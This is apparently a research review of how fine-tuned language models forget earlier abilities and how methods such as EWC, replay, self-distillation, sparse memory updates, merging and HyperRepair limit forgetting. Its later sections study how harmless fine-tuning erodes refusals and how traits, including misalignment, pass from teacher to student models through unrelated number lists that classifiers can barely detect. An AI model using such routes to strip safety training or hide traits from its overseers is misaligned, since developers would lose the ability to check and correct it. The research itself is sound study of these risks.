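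EWC is harder to apply to language models because few people have the parent's training data. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) describes an experiment that used EWC while training a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on Lithuanian. The old task was all of Gemma's pretraining, but the estimates of each weight's importance came from MMLU, whose exam-style questions may not reveal which weights matter for programming or French. MMLU was also among the tests after training, so a good score there would show only that EWC protected the material used to estimate importance. The clearest successes of EWC are still on small networks whose old data the researchers had.

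### Rehearsing without the old data

Replay, the machine version of system-level consolidation, mixes old examples into the new training data. This requires storing the old examples, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered impractical for large numbers of tasks.

Anthony Robins had proposed a way around this in 1995, which he called pseudorehearsal. Before a network learns anything new, the researcher feeds it random inputs and records its outputs. These pairs then replace the old examples. For instance, the two-weight model with weights (1,1) outputs 1.1 for the random input (0.2, 0.9). Once that pair is in the training data, any weight change that alters this output raises the loss.

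Random inputs work less well for language, because a random string of tokens looks nothing like the text a model learned from. But a language model can write text that resembles its own training data. Marek and colleagues use this text for replay, with the combined loss

total loss = loss on the new text + λ × replay loss

They tried two replay losses. One is the KL divergence between the parent's and child's next-token predictions on the replay text. The other is the ordinary next-token loss on that text, as in pretraining.

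When the parent wrote the replay text, the two have the same aim. The KL divergence of the child from the parent, over whole texts, is

KL(parent‖child) = average of [ln p_parent(text) − ln p_child(text)] over texts that the parent writes

Fine-tuning doesn't change the parent, so the first term is a constant. The other term is the average of −ln p_child(text), which is the child's next-token loss on the parent's own text. Reducing that loss therefore reduces the KL divergence by the same amount.

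In the capital-city example, if the parent gives London a probability of 0.9 and Dublin 0.1, about 90 of 100 sampled continuations are London and 10 are Dublin. A child with the same probabilities has an average loss of 0.325 on these samples, the lowest possible. A child that gives each city 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. The difference, 0.368, is KL(parent‖child) for the second child.

The equality holds only on average, so next-token training is noisier than training on the KL divergence. When the child is identical to its parent, the slope of the KL divergence is zero, but in next-token training a single sample of London gives a slope of −0.1 and a single sample of Dublin gives +0.9. These slopes cancel over many samples, because London appears nine times as often as Dublin, but not within a small batch.

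### What replay achieved

As a first test, Marek and colleagues taught a model with two million weights four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. In a second run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and had it write examples of the earlier ones, which eliminated the forgetting.

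They then tried replay on the 205-million-weight model that had learned less mathematics and forgotten more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. They weighted the replay loss ten times as heavily as the new loss (λ = 10). The KL penalty best preserved the model's predictions of general web text, and it worked as well with text written by the parent as with real pretraining text. Next-token replay was nearly as effective.

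Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was a harder case because its developers had trained it to answer requests and Marek and colleagues didn't have its pretraining data. When they gave it only the marker that opens a text, it produced text like that found in pretraining, including a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science, general knowledge and common sense.

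With a KL penalty, the model forgot almost nothing, whether the replay text was its own or came from the public pretraining data of Olmo 3. But next-token training on the Olmo text caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model was forced to learn yet another distribution. In the capital-city example, if the substitute text always continues with London, next-token training pushes the child's probability for London from 0.9 towards 1. A KL penalty on the same text pushes it back to 0.9, because the target is the parent's predictions, regardless of who wrote the text.

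This is strong evidence for the choice of penalty, but only for one model of this size and one new task. The tests were multiple-choice and the replay text resembled web pages more than conversations, so the result doesn't show whether this kind of replay preserves how a model behaves in a long chat. Replay also can't add capacity to a model that has none left, as the heavily pretrained six-million-weight model showed.

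### Protecting what nobody rehearsed

No replay set covers everything a parent knows, so it matters whether replay also protects knowledge outside the set. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned a parent model, Qwen3-4B, to identify the stance of Chinese texts. They mixed in questions and answers that a frozen copy of the parent had written for four known benchmarks, covering general knowledge, arithmetic, common sense and reading. They then tested the child on four other benchmarks.

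| Training | Gain on the new task | Average change on the four unrehearsed tests |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | about 28 points | −4.34 points |
| Replay of one benchmark | about 28 points | −3.99 points |
| Replay of four, real examples | about 28 points | +0.86 points |
| Replay of four, written by the parent | about 28 points | +1.07 points |

Broad rehearsal therefore protected performance on unrehearsed tests as well as rehearsed ones. The unrehearsed tests weren't very different from the replay set, though. They included arithmetic word problems and school science questions, and the replay set contains closely related examples of both.

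A parent model can sometimes help choose what to rehearse. Cho and colleagues limited rehearsal to two of four benchmarks and had Qwen3-4B choose the pair after giving it information about a new medical task. Its child kept 95.7% of its correct answers on the unrehearsed benchmarks, compared with 92.9% for random pairs. Smaller models chose no better than chance.

Those experiments added replay on top of the new examples. With a fixed budget, replay has to replace some of them. Replacing 59 of 256 medical examples with replay reduced the largest drop on an unrehearsed test from 1.56 points to 0.68, but it also cut the gain on medical questions from 1.17 points to 0.49. These figures are averages of only two runs, and using fewer medical examples would probably have reduced forgetting even without replay.

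### A model as its own teacher

Replay protects old knowledge by adding a second loss, whereas self-distillation is meant to make the new training itself less disruptive. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes a worked example, while the student's contains only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's for the same answer. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves during training without changing abruptly.

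This resembles the brain theory, with the prompt as the fast store whose content is gradually trained into the weights. It also keeps the target close to the parent. On a tool-use task, the teacher's KL divergence from the parent was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the same examples. A target this close to the parent should cause less forgetting, according to the argument in *RL's Razor*.

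The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 65.5% on six old tests before training.

| New task | Parent | SFT: new task | SFT: old tests | Self-distillation: new task | Self-distillation: old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 53.4% | 70.2% | 64.5% |
| Software tools | 42.9% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

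After SFT on chemistry, the model's instruction-following score fell from 74.3% to 35.3%, which accounted for over half of the net loss across all tests. Its general knowledge score fell much less, from 71.7% to 64.6%. Self-distillation therefore seems to protect the model's way of responding more than its factual knowledge, which SFT damaged less.

SFT could probably have forgotten less. Shenfeld and colleagues chose its settings only for accuracy on the new task and didn't try the lower learning rate that had worked well for Lin, Wang and colleagues. These choices could explain some of the forgetting, but not why self-distillation was more accurate on all three new tasks.

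Self-distillation also taught new facts well. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of test questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. Its score fell to 75% when the teacher saw only the article, without a worked answer. This may help explain why self-distillation did worse than SFT on varied examples in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, where the teacher's prompt contained only the fact. Their model was also smaller, which may matter because self-distillation depends on how well a model learns from its prompt. On chemistry, a model with three billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while one with 14 billion did seven points better.

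As a side effect, the student also copied wording it was not meant to learn. It sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although it had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely fixed this.

### Updating a few memory slots

Another approach limits which weights can change. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model of 1.3 billion weights in which a memory layer replaces one feed-forward layer. The memory layer holds a million key-value slots, and each token reads only a few dozen of them through each of four heads. New facts could in principle go into slots that little else uses.

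Updating every slot that a batch reads still causes forgetting, because some slots serve grammar or other general purposes. Lin and colleagues, who are not the group that studied learning rates, therefore score each slot by

share of this batch's reads × ln((B + 1)/(b + 1))

where B is the number of batches in a sample of general text and b is how many of those batches read the slot. With B = 1,000, a slot that takes 1% of the reads but appears in every general batch scores 0.01 × ln(1), or zero. A slot with 0.1% of the reads that appears in only nine general batches scores 0.001 × ln(100.1), or about 0.005. Training updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves everything else alone.

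Researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. These drops are relative to a low starting score, about 0.14 out of 1 in ordinary models that the training had hardly changed. The methods also started from different parent models, since sparse updates need one pretrained with a memory layer.

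The optimizer also affected forgetting. When all the methods used a version of Adam, sparse updates caused less forgetting than the others, and switching to plain gradient descent reduced it further. This may be because Adam turns tiny gradients into large steps, as Han and colleagues found. Plain gradient descent also reduced forgetting with full fine-tuning and LoRA, but it reduced learning too.

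Adding memory layers to a finished model seems to give a more modest benefit. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added them to a Qwen model with half a billion weights. Its score on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 points, and both measures of forgetting stayed within about one point of the original. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the exam score more but caused clearly more forgetting. Sparse updates may therefore cause less forgetting partly because the model learns less, at least when the memory layers are added to a finished model.

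### Mixing the child back with its parent

A developer who already has a forgetful child can try to repair it. The cheapest way is to merge it with its parent by averaging their weights:

merged weights = α × parent's weights + (1 − α) × child's weights

In the EWC example, ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights from (1,1) to (2,2). Merging the two models by averaging their weights gives (1.5,1.5), where the old loss is only 1.26 above its minimum instead of 5.05, and the new loss is 0.5 instead of the parent's 2. The merged model therefore avoids three-quarters of the damage and keeps three-quarters of the gain. EWC does better on both counts because it chooses a separate compromise for each weight. *Forget About It* (2025) shows that a gradient step on the EWC penalty alone is also a merge, which moves each weight a fraction ηF_i of the way back to the parent. With η = 0.05, the important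 weight would move halfway back and the unimportant one only 0.5% of the way.

The calculation assumes that both losses are shaped like smooth bowls. In a real network, the loss can rise between two distant sets of weights, making their average worse than either model. Harmon and colleagues merged three published seven-billion-weight models with their parents. Even a small share of the parent made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and OpenThinker3 much worse. The earlier OpenThinker model improved slightly overall but got a moderate number of questions wrong that it had answered correctly before the merge.

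Abro and Tahir, by contrast, repaired most of the damage in their fine-tuned models by simple mixing. The distance between parent and child may explain the difference, as Harmon and colleagues suspect that their models had moved further than those in most studies of merging. They also point out that successful merges often combine eight or more models, not two. Measuring the loss at several points between parent and child would show in advance whether a merge is likely to work.

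### Generating a repair

Merging changes the child for every prompt, including those on its new task. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the child's weights alone and add a small side network. The side network reads the child's internal states and corrects the last one before the model picks a token:

repaired state = child's state + gate × correction

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. Training pushes it towards 1 on general prompts and towards 0 on prompts from the child's speciality, where the child should behave as before.

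Training a side network for each child would take a lot of computation, so Tang and colleagues trained a hypernetwork, a network that produces the side network's weights. Its input is the average difference between the child's and parent's internal states on 150 general prompts. The hypernetwork learned from nine children of the same parent, then generated side networks to repair three more, which had learned to classify contract clauses, recognise requests to a voice assistant, or answer questions about a passage.

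Across two parents, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the repaired children reached 93.4% of their parents' average score on 15 general tests and kept 99.5% of their own scores on their specialities. Based on the published scores, the children had about 82% of their parents' average on the general tests before repair, so HyperRepair closed roughly 60% of the gap.

Some of that improvement is new learning, because the side networks trained on labelled examples for the same 15 tests. After the repair, one Qwen child scored 70.4% on a science test, compared with 51.4% for its parent. The Llama child that classified contracts had dropped from 64.0% to 28.1% on MMLU, and the repair raised its score to only 28.4%. Attaching a similar side network to the unchanged parents would show how much of the gain comes from training on the test tasks.

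### Cost and access

The methods differ as much in what they require as in how well they work.

| Method | Extra cost | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Storing the parent's weights and their importances, about 28 gigabytes for seven billion weights at two bytes per number | The parent, and data that represent the old tasks |
| Replay with a KL penalty | Writing the replay text, then running parent and child on a replay batch, by default a quarter the size of the new one | The parent, but no old data if it writes the text |
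| Self-distillation | About 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time | Worked examples, and a model that learns well from its prompt |
| Sparse memory updates | Counting slot use on 1,000 batches of general text, once | A model with a memory layer, and general text |
| Merging | Averaging two sets of weights and testing a few mixtures | The weights of parent and child |
| HyperRepair | Under a minute per child on one data-centre chip, plus 0.13% more weights that run at every token | Parent and child, a hypernetwork trained on other children of the same parent, and labelled general examples to train it |

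EWC can take less computation if the parent's developer kept the optimizer's saved values. Adam already tracks the typical squared gradient of every weight, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that these values worked slightly better than freshly computed importances in tests on image classifiers. People who download only the finished parent usually don't have them. Merging and HyperRepair both require comparing the child with the parent, so someone who has only the child can't use either method.

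## What happens to safety training and hidden traits

Fine-tuning may affect a parent model's refusals differently from its facts, even though both are stored in the same weights. A fact is relevant to only a few questions, but refusal is one kind of response to thousands of different requests, so a small change can affect all those refusals, much as changing b in the toy model of capitals affected every country.

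*DataShield* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning made language models more likely to comply with harmful requests, even though their internal states still separated those requests from harmless ones.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instructions and answers. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of responses with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset instead raised it to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat.

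Fine-tuning weakened safety training more for some kinds of request than for others. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. The batch-size result contrasts with that of Joshi and colleagues, who preserved old abilities by lowering the batch size and the learning rate together. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 only cut it to 22.1%.

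In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report less alarming results for newer models. They trained four small open models with LoRA for up to five passes, then gave 1,840 harmful requests to the most accurate child for each task. The table shows the percentage of responses marked as harmful by Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful responses.

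| Model | Before | After mathematics | After science with reasoning | After multiple choice | After true-or-false questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The two highest figures are weak evidence about safety because, after multiple-choice training, the Qwen models often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of these letters as unsafe. Most of the other changes are small, and some are improvements.

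The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Qi and colleagues measured safety after one pass. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful responses generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common again, but could not explain why. Vishnubhotla's team also used LoRA, whereas Qi's team trained all of Llama's weights. The parent model also matters. In *DataRx* (2026), a Mistral model with weak initial safety training lost much of it even at a learning rate of 0.00002, the rate Qi's team used for Llama.

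Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer can depend on the test. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B gave far fewer harmful responses to one set of requests and more to another. Published models also show no consistent change in safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke safety rules less often, and the average difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

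### Do aligned models spring back?

Alignment trains a model to behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing dangerous requests. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that aligned models are elastic, meaning further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on a token to which the model gives probability p, so a token with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit and one with 0.9 takes 0.15. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text needs. Ji and colleagues assume that the model compresses all its training data together, using average probabilities in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size. They then prove that when a little new data joins the pool, the fit to each older dataset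 worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

size of dataset × rise in the model's KL divergence from it ≈ the same for every dataset

Suppose a model was trained on 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data. New training that raises its divergence from the pretraining data by 0.001 would then raise its divergence from the alignment data by about 1. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

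The weakness of this theory is that it ignores the order of training. If McCloskey and Cohen's addition network had learned the ones and twos together, as the theory in effect assumes, it would have remembered both. The theory also has trouble explaining why alignment works at all. If the pretraining text contained 1,000 examples of complying with some kind of request for every refusal in the alignment data, the pooled probability of refusing would be about 0.001. Yet Llama-2-7b-Chat almost never gave the worst kind of response before Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it. Finally, according to the theorem, the fit to both older datasets gets worse, which is not the same as a return to pretraining.

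### Reverting quickly is not the same as resisting

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained later copies on text generated by earlier ones, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' text gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, one pair of losses was 0.159 and 0.202, but the smallest gap in any comparison was only 0.0002.

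However, none of these copies was the pretrained model. A later copy had already passed through the earlier copy's state, so training it back to that state was partly relearning, while training the earlier copy forward meant learning from new data. The result could be the savings effect, which doesn't require any pull from pretraining. The loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so KL divergence would be a fairer measure of how far each copy had to move.

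In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews started out more positive, but their positivity fell faster and ended up lower than that of the others. The decline then slowed. Replacing the reviews with safe and unsafe answers produced the same pattern. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. Longer pretraining had the same effect in versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

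Ji and colleagues interpret the fast fall as a rebound towards pretraining and the slow stage as resistance to moving further from it. But a model trained on negative reviews should start writing them even without a tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour, and learning curves usually flatten as the loss shrinks.

A simpler explanation is the difference in the amount of data. A behaviour learned from a few thousand examples is probably less firmly established than one learned from trillions of tokens, so the same weight changes disrupt it more. Alignment would then wear off before general knowledge, even without a force pulling the model back towards the parent's behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also attributes resistance to this difference when it restates the theory. Small datasets can also move a model towards safety. In Zheng and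 colleagues' experiment, ten refusal examples were enough to restore refusals, although earlier safety training may have helped.

Volume doesn't explain why the most positive models ended up the least positive. In the toy model with a single weight, when two copies are trained on the same text at a normal learning rate, the one that starts higher never ends up lower. Perhaps the extra reviews taught the models more about reviews in general, which helped them learn the negative ones. Giving another group of models the same number of neutral reviews first would test this. The faster fall after longer pretraining may come from the sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found, which made even random noise more damaging.

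If there is a pull towards the parent, it should also appear when the new training is unrelated to the behaviour. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that it does, but their training data consisted of helpful answers, which favour compliance regardless. Qwen3 4B gave fewer harmful responses after training on mathematics, so if such a pull exists, other effects can outweigh it.

### Safety training that outlasts later training

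Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one kind of alignment training survives reinforcement learning, using four versions of a small Claude model. The baseline had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on general conversations and tasks. The other three first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Then one had the same SFT as the baseline, one had SFT on harmlessness, and one had SFT on questions about its values.

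Kutasov and colleagues then trained all four versions with RL and, during training, tracked their behaviour in fictional ethical dilemmas, their answers about the constitution, and their results in an automated audit. The versions trained on the documents did better, and their advantage lasted through RL.

But this RL also trained for harmlessness, and the baseline's behaviour improved too. The result therefore shows only that the earlier training survived further training in the same direction. A long run of RL on programming or mathematics alone would be a harder test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models with eight billion weights are more direct evidence for that case, since their harm rates ended close to where they started after mathematics and science training. That evidence concerns responses to harmful requests, though, not how a model acts in a dilemma.

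### Traits passed on through unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also give a child a trait never mentioned in its training text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model could acquire a teacher model's trait from text unrelated to that trait, and called this subliminal learning. The traits included favourite animals and misalignment, and the text included lists of numbers, code and written reasoning.

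Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They prompted a teacher model to love pandas, for example, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded badly formatted lists and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never saw the panda prompt. A control student was fine-tuned on lists the same model wrote without the prompt.

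The effect held for several animals in Qwen2.5 7B and was larger for politicians. When the teacher's prompt concerned Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet a simple classifier could hardly tell a teacher's lists from control lists. Its AUC was 0.53, and guessing would score 0.5.

The effect did not appear consistently across traits or models. Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. The LessWrong forum post *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that fine-tuning on any data can shift such preferences, and that researchers may be tempted to focus on the traits that did transfer.

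### Why a shared parent helps

Cloud and colleagues explain the transfer with an argument about a single gradient step. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the parent's by a small change d. The student starts at the parent's weights and learns to copy the teacher's answer to an unrelated input x. In a linear model like the two-weight one, the student's step satisfies

(student's step)·d = η × (x·d)²

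A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. If that change doesn't affect the teacher's output on x, the student doesn't move. In a real network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of x.

In the two-weight model, suppose the parent has weights (1,1) and the teacher has weights (1.4,1). The trait is the output for input (1,0), which is 1 for the parent and 1.4 for the teacher. The student starts with the parent's weights and trains only on the teacher's output for input (1,1), which is 2.4, while its own is 2. With η = 0.5, one step moves the student's weights to (1.2,1.2). Its output for (1,1) now matches the teacher's, and its output for (1,0) has risen from 1 to 1.2, halfway to the teacher's, without any training on that input.

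A student that starts with weights (0,3) outputs 3 for the input (1,1). Training it to match the teacher's output of 2.4 lowers both weights by 0.3, so its output for (1,0) falls from 0 to −0.3, further from the teacher's 1.4. Imitation on unrelated inputs therefore does not necessarily transfer a trait when teacher and student start from different weights.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the argument guarantees only the first step, close to the shared start. The argument also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a prompt changes only the teacher's internal states. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) covers that case by treating the prompt as a vector added to those states, which the student's weights learn to imitate. Consistent with this, traits that such a vector couldn't produce directly, such as a love of raccoons, didn't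 transfer.

### When hidden traits transfer

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) reported that the effect was strongest at middling LoRA ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt from its training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. A test with a different prompt could therefore miss most of the trait.

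In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected the claim about LoRA in November. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time with rank-1 LoRA and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning.

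LoRA itself isn't the cause, since full fine-tuning could also transfer the trait with far more data. Penalties on the size of the weight change strengthened the transfer too, as did more distinct lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that limiting weight changes favours simple solutions, and that the simplest way to fit the teacher's numbers may include adopting its preference. Limits that reduce forgetting of old knowledge can therefore make hidden traits more likely to transfer.

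Teacher and student don't strictly need the same parent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used versions of the 160-million-weight Pythia model that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining text, or both. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
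|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The last row would rarely exceed about 2% by chance, so some transfer happened without a shared parent. That transfer was usually tiny. A shared parent, which lineage scores are meant to detect, made transfer much stronger.

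Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random lists that kept only these frequencies. The lists preserved 40–92% of the preference transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo models with about a billion weights.

Skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student got better at counting letters by training on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, though it stayed far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.
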